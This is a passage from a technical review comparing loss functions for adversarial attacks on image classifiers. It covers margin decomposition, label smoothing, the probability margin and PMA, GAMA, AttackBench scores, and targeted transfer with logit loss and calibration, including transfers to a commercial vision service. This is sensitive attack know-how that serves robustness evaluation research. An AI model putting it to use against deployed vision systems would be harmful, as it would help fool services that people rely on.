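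MD adds much less to a full AutoAttack evaluation. Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with MD and its targeted version, and robust accuracy fell by at most 0.40 points on 20 CIFAR-10 models. The advantage may be larger on ImageNet. MD alone reduced the robust accuracy of XCiT-S, a vision transformer, to 40.26%, while RobustBench lists 41.78% under AutoAttack. However, the two figures come from separate evaluations.

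### Loss, step size or starting point

MD differs from ordinary PGD in both its loss and its step sizes, so either could contribute to the gap of 20 to 28 points between them on the first four models.

Restarts did little to strengthen PGD. When Ma and colleagues gave it 100 restarts of 400 steps each, accuracy on the four models was 0.8 to 1.6 points lower than under a 40-step attack. Adding momentum made PGD weaker on three of the models, but lowered the accuracy of the bilateral training model by 9 points.

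The starting point matters much more. ODI used the same number of restarts and the same small step size as PGD, yet it closed between 69% and 90% of the gap to MD. It also uses the margin in place of cross-entropy, but that change alone did not make PGD any stronger on these models. Two initial steps in a random logit direction were evidently enough to get many of the attacks unstuck.

Step size also matters. MD became clearly stronger on the four models as its initial step grew from 2/255 towards 20/255. Targeted attacks on adversarial interpolation give further evidence: a targeted margin with a fixed step of 0.8/255 left 66.30% accuracy, while targeted MD and targeted DLR, which both start with steps of 2ε, left 37.54% and 37.53%. Targeted DLR never isolates one half of the margin, so isolating a half was not necessary for this result. However, DLR's denominator can reduce the weight on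 the true class, which may have helped on these models.

The loss still has an effect of its own. Only the loss differed in the 20-step comparison, and MD's sequence of losses also helped SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. It raised SPSA's success rate by 11 to 17 points on three of the models, with the same number of iterations and samples.

The order of the stages had a smaller effect. On adversarial interpolation, the standard order left 45.07% accuracy. Dropping the full-margin stage raised this to 45.72%, and running the full margin first raised it to 47.08%. All three are far below the 73.05% that PGD left.

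The most informative control would be to run the full margin through both stages of MD's step schedule on the four affected models. Ma and colleagues report it only for the networks they trained to study label smoothing.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains a network on labels that move some weight from the true class to the wrong ones. Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training all use it. Ma and colleagues name it as a major cause of imbalance, because it encourages equal logits for all the wrong classes, which makes those logits less sensitive to changes in the image.

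To test this, they trained networks with and without smoothing. The last four columns use MD's step schedule, and the figures are robust accuracy:

| Training | PGD, cross-entropy | Runner-up's half | True class's half | Full margin | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 7.87% | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Adversarial | 47.25% | 61.10% | 55.07% | 48.47% | 46.31% |
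| Adversarial, smoothed | 48.67% | 52.19% | 48.82% | 48.37% | 46.60% |

Smoothing makes the ordinary network look slightly robust to PGD, but an attack on the full margin, without any decomposition, removes nearly all of that apparent robustness. Another attack with the same margin loss but a different optimiser setup left the smoothed network with 49.27% accuracy. Something other than the loss must have weakened that attack, because it also left the unsmoothed network with 37.73% accuracy, while a single full-size sign step left only 31.96%.

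On the adversarially trained networks, MD beats the full margin by 2.16 points without smoothing and by 1.77 points with it. If smoothing caused the full margin to fail, MD's advantage should be larger with smoothing. The runner-up's half is also weaker than the full margin on the smoothed network, unlike on the four affected defences.

The results support part of the explanation. With smoothing, the true class's half alone is almost as strong as the full margin, which suggests it largely determines the margin's direction. The imbalance ratio also rose, especially for the ordinary network. Smoothing therefore seems to produce an imbalance, but the experiment does not show that it is large enough to mislead an attack on the full margin.

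### Alternating between whole losses

MD may also benefit simply from changing its loss partway through. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) makes this argument after testing a simpler method, which divides a 100-step PGD run into equal stages and uses a different complete loss in each. Every stage starts from the image where the previous one ended.

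Switching from cross-entropy to the logit margin or DLR gave lower robust accuracy than either loss alone on all 25 defended models tested. Switching from the margin to DLR made almost no difference, probably because the two losses are similar. Cross-entropy worked better as the first loss than as the second on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found the same order better with APGD.

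Antoniou and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a linear classifier on which the margin fails and cross-entropy succeeds. The cause there is the choice of wrong class, not an imbalance between halves. The runner-up's boundary is 0.72 away, while the third class's is 0.50 away. (The stated budget is 0.4, so with the numbers as printed no attack could succeed.)

Their experiments on the CIFAR-10 models separate the sources of the gain. Each row below adds one change to the attack in the row above, and the figures are averages over the 15 models.

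| Change | Further drop in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two separate 50-step runs, one per loss, instead of the better single loss for 100 steps | 0.77 points |
| Start the margin run where the cross-entropy run ended | 0.28 points |
| Add DLR as a third stage, still with 100 steps in total | 0.04 points |
| Replace the fixed step size with MD's schedule | 0.15 points |
| Use five random restarts, with five times as many steps | 0.09 points |

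Most of the improvement comes from giving the attack two chances at each image, each with a different loss. Starting the second attempt from the first one's result adds a further improvement about a third as large. Antoniou and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the two losses, but it never did as well as alternating between them and was sometimes weaker than the better loss alone.

With the same step schedule and no restarts, the three-stage attack gave lower robust accuracy than MD on 13 of the 15 models, by an average of 0.15 points on those 13. The three-stage attack never isolates one half of the margin, so Antoniou and colleagues suggest that MD's advantage may come from switching losses rather than from rebalancing the gradient.

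They offer a similar explanation for GAMA, an attack that Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues introduced in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020). GAMA adds a term to the margin that compares the model's outputs on the original and altered images. This term starts with 50 times the margin's weight and fades to zero over the first quarter of the run, so the loss changes gradually. The three-stage attack was stronger than GAMA on 11 of the 15 models and tied on two.

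This explanation is plausible for ordinary adversarially trained models, where MD's gains are small anyway. But the 15 models don't include any of the four where the runner-up's half beat the full margin. On those four, cross-entropy performed almost the same as the misleading half, so starting with cross-entropy might help much less.

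## Which loss finds the most adversarial examples on defended models

On average over many defended models, attacks with a margin loss find more adversarial examples than attacks with cross-entropy. But a few unusual defences produce most of that difference, and on many ordinary adversarially trained models the two losses give results within a point or two of each other. Averages and counts below without a named source come from the published per-model figures.

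### The 2020 comparison

Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, using 100 iterations and five restarts for every loss. They ran APGD and six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum). The PGD column below shows the version with momentum and a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget, which most often gave the lowest robust accuracy.

| Loss | Mean robust accuracy, PGD | Mean robust accuracy, APGD |
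|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR, untargeted | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin lowers the mean by about 4.5 points under either optimiser. Replacing PGD with APGD lowers it by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss. The two margin losses are level under PGD, but DLR's mean is 0.93 points lower under APGD.

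The results for individual models look quite different from the means. These are APGD figures on CIFAR-10, rounded to whole points:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 60% | 61% | 62% |
| TRADES | 55% | 54% | 54% |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 56% | 44% | 45% |
| Pang and colleagues, without it | 86% | 0% | 0% |
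| Adversarial interpolation | 69% | 64% | 49% |
| Bilateral training, second model | 68% | 64% | 37% |

The logit margin was stronger than DLR on at least 18 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, usually by less than a point. DLR has the lower mean because of five models: adversarial interpolation, feature scattering, sensible training and two versions of bilateral training. Without those five, the logit margin's mean would be about 0.6 points lower than DLR's. All five use defences with imbalanced gradients, where DLR's denominator may help.

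Croce and Hein also compared the losses model by model, across APGD and all versions of PGD. The logit margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so they consider DLR more stable. The largest gap under APGD alone was 27 points, on the second bilateral-training model.

Cross-entropy's mean also depends on a few models. Three of them account for about three quarters of the gap between its mean and the logit margin's: the Pang model without adversarial training, the Atzmon model with its huge logits, and an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues. Cross-entropy was stronger than the logit margin on at least 8 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models.

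The losses hardly differed on the six models trained for L2 robustness. On the five CIFAR-10 models among them, one APGD run with cross-entropy left accuracy 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than five runs with untargeted DLR did. The small differences may be due more to the models than to the norm, since the L2 group includes none of the defences on which cross-entropy fails badly.

### The largest shortfall

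An evaluator does not know in advance whether a new defence is unusual, so an attack's worst case matters as well as its mean. For each attack in AutoAttack, Croce and Hein identified the model on which it fell furthest behind the best single attack.

| Attack | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89 points |
| Square Attack | 70 points |
| FAB, targeted | 59 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Under 12 points |

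Cross-entropy fell more than 20 points short on eight models. Its worst result was on the Pang model without adversarial training, where it left 89.48% accuracy and targeted DLR left 0%. Targeted DLR did worst on Xiao and colleagues' model, which has discontinuous outputs, and Square Attack did best there.

The budgets in this table are unequal, with 100 steps for cross-entropy and 900 for targeted DLR. Giving cross-entropy five restarts lowered the Pang model's accuracy only from 89.48% to 85.58%. Untargeted DLR with five restarts stayed within 13 points of the best single attack. The difference in worst cases therefore comes mostly from the loss and only a little from the extra runs.

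### Randomised defences

A randomised defence contains a random component, so the classifier may give different answers for the same image. Cross-entropy did better than untargeted DLR on all nine of Croce and Hein's tests of such defences. The table shows the six at a budget of 8/255:

| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 48.81% | 49.37% |
| Yang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 30.1% | 31.9% |
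| Yang and colleagues, without it | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| JEM-10 | 11.69% | 15.88% |
| JEM-1 | 9.15% | 13.85% |
| JEM-0 | 7.19% | 12.63% |

Croce and Hein explain that maximising cross-entropy minimises the model's confidence in the true class. Against a randomised classifier, an image that is only just misclassified on one run may be classified correctly on the next, so the wrong class needs a larger lead over the true class. They left FAB out of the tests on the first three defences because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary.

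The results support this explanation only weakly. Cross-entropy's lead is largest on the three JEM models, but Croce and Hein note that the random component of JEM-0 has little influence. They attacked JEM-0 as if it were deterministic and reused the resulting images on JEM-1 and JEM-10, so the three rows are effectively one experiment. On the other three defences, cross-entropy led by 0.6 to 2.8 points. It also led untargeted DLR by about 1.5 points on the Mądry model, which is not randomised. The test also leaves out the unclamped logit margin, which keeps increasing the wrong class's lead after the attack succeeds.

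### The gradient of the probability margin

The next loss to improve on these averages was the probability margin, p_max - p_y, where p_max is the largest wrong-class probability. It had done badly in 2017, but Xie, Zheng and colleagues proposed it for fixed-budget attacks in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024). It is positive exactly when the logit margin is, so the guarantee that Robey and colleagues proved for the true maximum also applies to it.

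The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. Multiplying both sides by p gives the gradient of each probability, and subtracting one from the other gives:

```
gradient of (p_max - p_y) = p_y   · gradient of (-log p_y)
                          + p_max · gradient of (log p_max)
```

The first gradient on the right is that of untargeted cross-entropy. The second is that of targeted cross-entropy aimed at the runner-up, with the sign set so that the attacker maximises it. Here are the two parts for the running example, with logits (6, 4, 1, -1):

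| Part | Weight | Gradient before weighting | Gradient after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.875 | (-0.125, 0.118, 0.006, 0.001) | (-0.109, 0.104, 0.005, 0.001) |
| Targeted | 0.118 | (-0.875, 0.882, -0.006, -0.001) | (-0.104, 0.104, -0.001, ~0) |
| Sum | | | (-0.213, 0.208, 0.004, 0.001) |

The logit margin is made of the same two parts, because it equals log p_max - log p_y. It gives both a weight of 1. In the probability margin, the untargeted part outweighs the targeted part by a factor of exp(lead), which is 7.4 at a lead of 2 and falls to 1 at a tie. Adding the parts together class by class gives:

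```
true class:             -p_y · (1 - p_y + p_max)
runner-up:               p_max · (1 + p_y - p_max)
other wrong class i:     p_i · (p_y - p_max)
```

The last line shows how the attack changes direction as it proceeds. While the true class is well ahead, the loss pushes up every wrong class, as cross-entropy does. At the boundary, p_y equals p_max, so the other classes no longer contribute and the direction exactly matches the logit margin's. The table gives the runner-up's share of the upward push when the true class has a probability of 0.5, the runner-up has 0.2 and the remaining classes share 0.3, and again when the true class and the runner-up later tie.

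| Probabilities (true, runner-up, rest) | Cross-entropy | Probability margin | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 40% | 74% | 100% |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 | 54% | 100% | 100% |

Yu and Xu's MIFPE loss makes a similar shift towards the runner-up, but unlike the probability margin, it works at any scale of the logits.

On an overconfident model, the probability margin saturates along with cross-entropy. The runner-up's probability cannot exceed 1 - p_y, so the true-class component of its gradient can be at most twice as large as cross-entropy's. With ordinary softmax code in single precision, the running example fails at the same scales as with cross-entropy. The true-class component rounds to zero at 10 times the original scale, and every component rounds to zero at 100 times.

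### Results on 29 leading models

Xie and colleagues tested the loss on RobustBench's top models at the time: 10 for CIFAR-10, 8 for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet. The L∞ budget was 8/255 for the first two datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and each untargeted attack had 100 steps. The table averages the results over each dataset's models.

| Dataset and attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin |
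|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 70.55% | 68.64% | 68.58% | 68.26% |
| CIFAR-10, APGD | 70.40% | 68.54% | 68.39% | 68.16% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 41.14% | 38.36% | 38.21% | 37.74% |
| CIFAR-100, APGD | 41.08% | 38.28% | 38.15% | 37.63% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 56.66% | 56.25% | 55.63% | 54.28% |
| ImageNet, APGD | 56.36% | 56.07% | 55.61% | 54.24% |

The probability margin was the strongest of the four losses on all 29 models, under both PGD and APGD. Its advantage over the best of the other three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points and was largest on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the classes ranked below the runner-up can hold much of the probability, and a loss that includes them early in the attack can differ more from the logit margin. Two of the printed differences for CIFAR-100 do not match the accuracies beside them, so the averages here use the accuracies.

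DLR no longer has a lower mean than the logit margin on these models, and under PGD the logit margin was stronger on 28 of the 29. This is consistent with the 2020 results, where DLR's lower mean came from a few defences with imbalanced gradients.

One model, a defence that mixes several classifiers, distorts the ImageNet average for cross-entropy. PGD left it with 67.55% accuracy when using cross-entropy and 59.79% when using the logit margin. Cross-entropy was stronger than DLR on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models.

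Xie and colleagues' other results include two methods that the four-loss comparison leaves out, MIFPE and the alternating attack of Antoniou and colleagues. They also put the probability margin into the two-stage schedule of the margin decomposition (MD) attack and call the result the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). These are the mean robust accuracies:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
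|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, probability margin | 68.26% | 37.74% | 54.28% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 67.67% | 37.12% | 54.22% |
| PGD, alternating losses | 67.65% | 37.14% | 53.85% |
| MD, logit margin | 67.60% | 37.05% | 53.93% |
| PMA | 67.48% | 36.98% | 53.66% |
| AutoAttack | 67.40% | 36.82% | 53.54% |

Under plain PGD, MIFPE beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models, usually by about half a percentage point. The exception was the ImageNet model that mixes classifiers, where MIFPE left 62.53% accuracy and the probability margin left 59.20%. So although the probability margin is the best of the four losses in the first table, MIFPE usually beats it when both use the same optimiser.

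PMA was the strongest single attack on every model, but it beat the next best by at most about 0.2 points. Its average was within about 0.2 points of AutoAttack's on each dataset. On one ImageNet model and 10,000 images, PMA took 718 seconds, compared with 22,328 for AutoAttack.

The first stage of PMA uses either -p_y or p_max alone. The gradient of -p_y is p_y times that of cross-entropy, and a sign step ignores the factor p_y, so both losses give the same step. Xie and colleagues used one restart, for which the printed rule selects -p_y. As tested, PMA is therefore equivalent to about 25 steps of cross-entropy followed by 75 of the probability margin. Antoniou and colleagues had already found that this order of losses works better.

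The adversarial examples that PMA misses mostly need a different target class rather than a different untargeted loss. On the ten CIFAR-10 models, adding PGD with cross-entropy to PMA lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 points, while adding APGD aimed at nine target classes lowered it by 0.05 to 0.52 points. PMA combined with targeted APGD gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time.

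Xie and colleagues then attacked five ImageNet models on images from a captioned web dataset. Since those images have no ImageNet labels, an attack succeeded if it changed the model's original prediction. On a sample of 10,000 images, a Swin-L model kept 20.66% of its predictions under PGD with cross-entropy, 19.06% with the logit margin, 17.38% with the probability margin and 16.54% under PMA. The losses rank in the same order as on ImageNet. However, many of these images may not show any of the classes the models were trained on, so the low percentages are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

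### Effects of the optimiser and the budget

The probability margin's advantage over the logit margin depends on which attack uses it. Under PGD, replacing the logit margin with the probability margin lowered mean accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on ImageNet. Under the MD schedule, the same replacement lowered it by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Moving the probability margin from PGD to the MD schedule lowered accuracy by another 0.6 to 0.8 points. The schedule changes both the step sizes and the first-stage loss, and either or both could have caused this drop.

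A poor optimiser can matter more than the choice of loss. Xie and colleagues repeated their attacks on six models with Adam instead of sign steps. On one CIFAR-10 model, PMA reduced accuracy to 67.72% with sign steps but only to 71.9% with Adam. PGD with sign steps on cross-entropy, the weakest loss in that test, reduced it to 70.65%, so it beat PMA with Adam. Switching to Adam did not change which loss was strongest, since the probability margin still beat the other three losses in plain PGD on all six models.

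The best step size also depends on the defence. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with DLR on the second bilateral-training model left 54.84% accuracy with steps of a tenth of the budget and 35.15% with steps of twice the budget. On Carmon and colleagues' model, the larger steps made the attack slightly weaker, leaving 62.41% accuracy instead of 60.98%. Croce and Hein suggest that very large steps turn PGD into an informed random search, which works better when a defence has made the gradients unreliable. Comparing losses at one fixed step size can therefore favour the loss that works best at that size.

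Each loss must also get the same number of steps. Among the 42 undefended image encoders that Huang and colleagues tested, 17 lost at least 20 points when the attack grew from 10 steps to 200. If an evaluator gave one loss 10 steps and another 200 on such a model, the difference in results would mostly reflect the number of steps. On the defended models that Croce and Hein examined, PGD usually levelled off after a few iterations, so extra steps at a fixed step size had less effect.

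### Why the same loss failed in 2017

In Carlini and Wagner's test of seven objectives, attacks using the probability margin reached only 44% of random targets. Three differences between the experiments could explain why this loss does so well now.

1. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest perturbation, where the size of the gradient matters. Fixed-budget attacks with sign steps ignore it.
2. Their networks had no defence and could be very confident. Adversarially trained models tend to have smaller leads, and Yu and Xu measured leads of at most 10 on two of them. At a lead of 10, single precision still represents both components of the gradient well.
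3. Their targets were random or deliberately difficult, so the target's probability was often close to zero at the start. An untargeted attack uses the runner-up, which has the highest probability of all the wrong classes.

Xie and colleagues' main experiments do not test these explanations, because all 29 models were adversarially trained. They also report that PMA was the strongest attack on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, but a useful test of saturation would need a model whose leads are known to be large. One could multiply a defended model's logits by 1, 10 and 100 and repeat the attack at each scale. The formula predicts that, in single precision, the probability margin would fail at leads above about 100, while the logit margin would be unaffected. The probability margin should therefore also fail on the Atzmon model, whose leads are in the thousands.

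An evaluator can reduce the risk by first measuring how far the top logit is above the others. If the gap is large, the logit margin is the safer choice, unless the attack rescales the logits before computing the probabilities.

### GAMA, an earlier probability-margin attack

Sriramanan and colleagues had used a probability margin in a fixed-budget attack in 2020. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) adds the squared distance between the model's current probabilities and those for the original image:

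```
loss = p_max - p_y + λ · (sum over all classes of (p_i - original p_i)²)
```

They chose a margin loss because earlier work had found it stronger than cross-entropy. But the two papers they cite for this, by Carlini and Wagner and by Gowal and colleagues, favour margins on logits.

The extra term is meant to help the attack find a class with a nearby boundary without trying every target. Its gradient weights each class's probability by how far that probability has already moved. Suppose the original probabilities are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), with the true class first, and random noise changes them to (0.66, 0.19, 0.15). With λ = 50, the weights on the gradients of the three probabilities are:

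| Part of the loss | True class | Runner-up | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | -1 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra term | -4 | -1 | 5 |
| Total | -5 | 0 | 5 |

The attack now raises the probability of the third class instead of the runner-up, because that probability responded more easily to the noise. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum. The evidence from the noise may be wrong, so λ falls linearly to zero and the later steps maximise the margin alone.

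They also explain the extra term as a way to smooth the loss, using a one-dimensional example. An attacker who starts at x = -2 and climbs 1 - x(x - 2)(x + 1)² in small steps gets stuck at x = -1, where the value is 1. The highest point is at about x = 1.37, where the value is about 5.85. Adding (x + 2)² removes the lower peak, so the attacker keeps climbing to the right and ends at the higher peak as the added term fades.

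GAMA's extra term has no gradient at the original image because the probabilities haven't changed there. GAMA therefore starts by randomly moving every colour value to one edge of its allowed range, which takes the image further from the original than uniform noise would. The formula in the paper's text measures how far the probabilities have moved from those of the original image, but the printed algorithm measures from those of the noisy starting image. The algorithm's version of the term has no effect at the first step, so an implementation should follow the formula in the text.

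GAMA has two versions. The PGD version is stronger with 100 steps, and the other is stronger with only 10. That second version uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which replaces the current perturbation with a weighted average of itself and a full-size sign step:

```
new perturbation = (1 - γ) · old perturbation + γ · ε · sign(gradient)
```

Both parts of the average lie within the budget, so the result does too. Since γ starts large and shrinks, the attack can move far in its first few steps.

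Sriramanan and colleagues report that GAMA was the strongest single attack on several defences. Antoniou and colleagues' three-stage attack later beat it on most of the models they tested. GAMA's loss also saturates on an overconfident model, because its margin and its extra term are both computed from probabilities that barely change.

### Recent benchmarks

AttackBench compares whole attacks by how close they come to the best result that any attack in a fixed collection achieves. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, describe its method and extend it to combinations of attacks. For every image, the benchmark records the smallest successful perturbation that each attack finds. These distances give a curve of robust accuracy at every budget, and a stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve. The best distance for each image, whichever attack found it, gives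 a reference curve. The score is then:

```
optimality = (A - area for this attack) / (A - area for the reference)

A = clean accuracy · budget at which the reference reaches zero accuracy
```

If A is 0.90, the attack's area is 0.45, and the reference area is 0.40, the optimality is (0.90 − 0.45)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.45/0.50, or 90%. An attack scores 100% only if it matches the reference at every budget. The reference is only the best of the attacks in the collection, so a weakness they all share would not lower any score.

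Such a score cannot show which loss is best, because each attack uses its own loss, optimiser and search for the smallest perturbation. Scionis and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They adapted APGD to search for small perturbations and included a cross-entropy version and a DLR version in their collection of attacks. A greedy algorithm then allocated a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes) to the attacks that most improved average optimality on 17 training models. The table shows how many queries each version received, including restarts and targeted runs.

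| Norm and total queries | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4,000 | 800 | 2,400 | 800 |
| L∞, 12,000 | 3,200 | 4,300 | 4,500 |
| L2, 4,000 | 500 | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| L2, 12,000 | 1,100 | 1,800 | 9,100 |
| L1, 4,000 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| L1, 12,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The algorithm could have dropped either loss but always kept both. It favoured DLR for L∞ and L2 attacks, and cross-entropy for L1 attacks, where the perturbation is concentrated on fewer values. The two losses evidently succeed on partly different images, so adding a second loss can find more adversarial examples than more restarts of the first. None of the APGD versions in the collection used the logit margin, the probability margin or MIFPE, so the allocation does not show how those losses would have ranked.

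Scionis and colleagues tested the resulting combinations on 13 defences that the algorithm had not seen, using 1,000 images for each. With 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 10 defences for L∞, 12 for L2 and all 13 for L1. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries at its standard budget, so part of the gain at 12,000 may come from the extra computation. However, the L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 defences with only 4,000 queries.

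The L∞ differences were less than one percentage point of optimality on every held-out defence. The largest L2 difference was 4.75 points, on an ImageNet model. The comparison is also approximate, because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. Scionis and colleagues estimated its curve by running it at ten budgets per model and drawing straight lines between the results.

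## What the loss should do after the first success

An evaluator who only counts errors on one model can stop attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. Two other tasks require the attack to continue, but they need opposite behavior from the loss. When the altered image must also fool a second model, the loss should keep pushing the image further into the wrong class. When one perturbation must change many decisions, such as the label of every pixel in a street scene, the loss should put less weight on the decisions that are already wrong and more on the rest. The worked examples and gradients below come from the loss formulas unless a source is named.

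### Kappa and transfer

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker did not use to make it. An attacker who cannot compute a model's gradients can therefore craft images on a substitute model. But an image that barely crosses the substitute's decision boundary may not cross the other model's. Carlini and Wagner tested whether raising κ, the lead at which their loss goes flat, solves this problem.

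Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models, each on half of the training data, then attacked one and tried the resulting images on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly as κ, the required logit lead, went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. A lead of 20 is large compared with the logits of the undistilled network described earlier.

Carlini and Wagner then replaced the second model with one trained by defensive distillation at temperature 100. Transfer still reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. They could therefore break distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They recommend testing any new defence the same way, by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an unprotected model and showing that these fail to transfer to the defended model.

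Their attack has no fixed budget, so a larger κ also produces a larger perturbation. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from the model's confidence and how much from the larger perturbation. Experiments with a fixed budget avoid this problem.

### The plain logit loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, use a loss that raises the target's logit and ignores every other class:

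```
logit loss = z_t      (gradient: 1 for the target, 0 for all other classes)
```

The loss has no clamp, and its gradient stays the same however far the target leads.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each with an assigned target class, and allowed every colour value to change by up to 16 levels out of 255. The attack took sign steps of 2 levels and used three standard methods for improving transfer: momentum, a smoothed gradient, and random resizing and padding of the image at each step. The table shows how often images created using a ResNet-50 caused a DenseNet-121 to predict the target class. Po+Trip is an earlier loss that Li and colleagues designed to stop the gradient from shrinking.

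| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit loss | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

Earlier studies of targeted transfer typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, when the three losses are less than three points apart. The logit loss clearly outperforms the other two only when the attack continues long after it has fooled the source model.

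The advantage also depends on how different the models are. When the attack used several source models, some of them similar in design to the test model, average success after 100 steps was 87.7% with cross-entropy and 88.1% with the logit loss. With a VGG-16 as the only source, attacks transferred to DenseNet-121 0.1% of the time with cross-entropy and 13.2% with the logit loss. Zhao and colleagues also sent 100 altered images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. The target appeared among the returned labels for 18 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy.

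The simple attack with the logit loss was competitive with TTP, a method that trains an image generator for each target class on additional data. With ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the test model, TTP succeeded more often at a budget of 16 levels (79.6% to 75.9%) but less often at 8 levels (37.5% to 44.5%). With four ResNets as sources and a budget of 8, the logit loss succeeded 92.6% of the time and TTP 63.2%.

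Zhao and colleagues also compared the logit loss with Carlini and Wagner's loss at several values of κ, and the logit loss transferred much better at every setting. Raising κ helped Carlini and Wagner's loss up to a point and then made it worse, and removing the clamp worked about as well as a good κ. They suggest that Carlini and Wagner's loss lowers the competing logits in a way that interferes with raising the target's. Continuing to push after the first success therefore helps in both the MNIST and the ImageNet experiments, but a larger lead over the nearest rival is not necessarily the best aim.

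### Why targeted cross-entropy stalls

The gradient of targeted cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit has size 1 - p_t, where p_t is the target's predicted probability. Zhao and colleagues argue that p_t soon gets close to 1, so the gradient vanishes and further steps achieve little.

*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) observed the stall directly by tracking the logits of 50 images during attacks on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes grew quickly to around 10 and then stayed there, while the target's logit and the other classes' logits fell together. With the logit loss, the target's logit and its lead kept rising, and so did the logits of some other classes.

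The shrinking factor cannot be the whole explanation, because these attacks take sign steps and their momentum step rescales each new gradient to the same total size. Rounding is also a weak explanation, since at a lead of 10 it changes the target's component by only about 0.1%.

The same objection applies to Zhao and colleagues' account of why Po+Trip did badly with varied source models. They argue that its growing gradient makes the steps too large, but a sign step has a fixed size. Gradient size could matter in these tests only if the attack adds the source models' losses together, because it would then affect how much each model influences the step.

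The direction of the gradient is a more likely cause. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit and lowers those of the strongest competing classes, which often look like the target. The attack may therefore avoid features that these classes share with the target, although another model might rely on those features to recognise it. This is a conjecture, but experiments with rescaled logits support the idea that direction matters.

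### Logit calibration

Weng and colleagues tried three ways of rescaling the logits, a step they call calibration. They write each logit as z_i = W_i · φ + b_i, where φ is the list of features entering the network's last layer, and W_i and b_i are the weights and bias for class i.

```
temperature:  cross-entropy on z / T
margin:       cross-entropy on z / (largest logit - second-largest logit)
angle:        (W_t · φ) / (length of W_t × length of φ), which the attacker maximises
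```

The margin version uses the same rescaling as Yu and Xu's MIFPE loss with T = 1, but for a targeted attack. Once the target class has the largest logit, its rescaled margin over the runner-up is always 1, so its calibrated probability stays below 0.731. The angle version turns the feature vector towards the target's weight vector, ignoring the magnitude of both, and uses no softmax.

The running example shows how rescaling changes the direction. Suppose an attack towards class 2 has reached the logits (4, 14, 1, -1). The table gives the size of the target's gradient component and the share of the downward push that each of the other classes receives.

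| Loss | Target's component | Class 1 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.000048 | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 0.046 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 0.0073 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Logit loss | 1 | None | None | None |

Margin calibration gives the same result as T = 10 here, because the lead is 10 and the calculation treats the lead as a constant. As T grows, the downward push spreads evenly over all the rivals. Weng and colleagues show that with 1,000 classes this even push almost disappears, because the weights W_i average to nearly zero. The gradient of cross-entropy with a large T then points in the same direction as the gradient of the logit loss.

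Their results follow this prediction. The figures are targeted success rates on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps, averaged over five runs:

| Loss | Source: ResNet-50 | Source: VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 7.8% |
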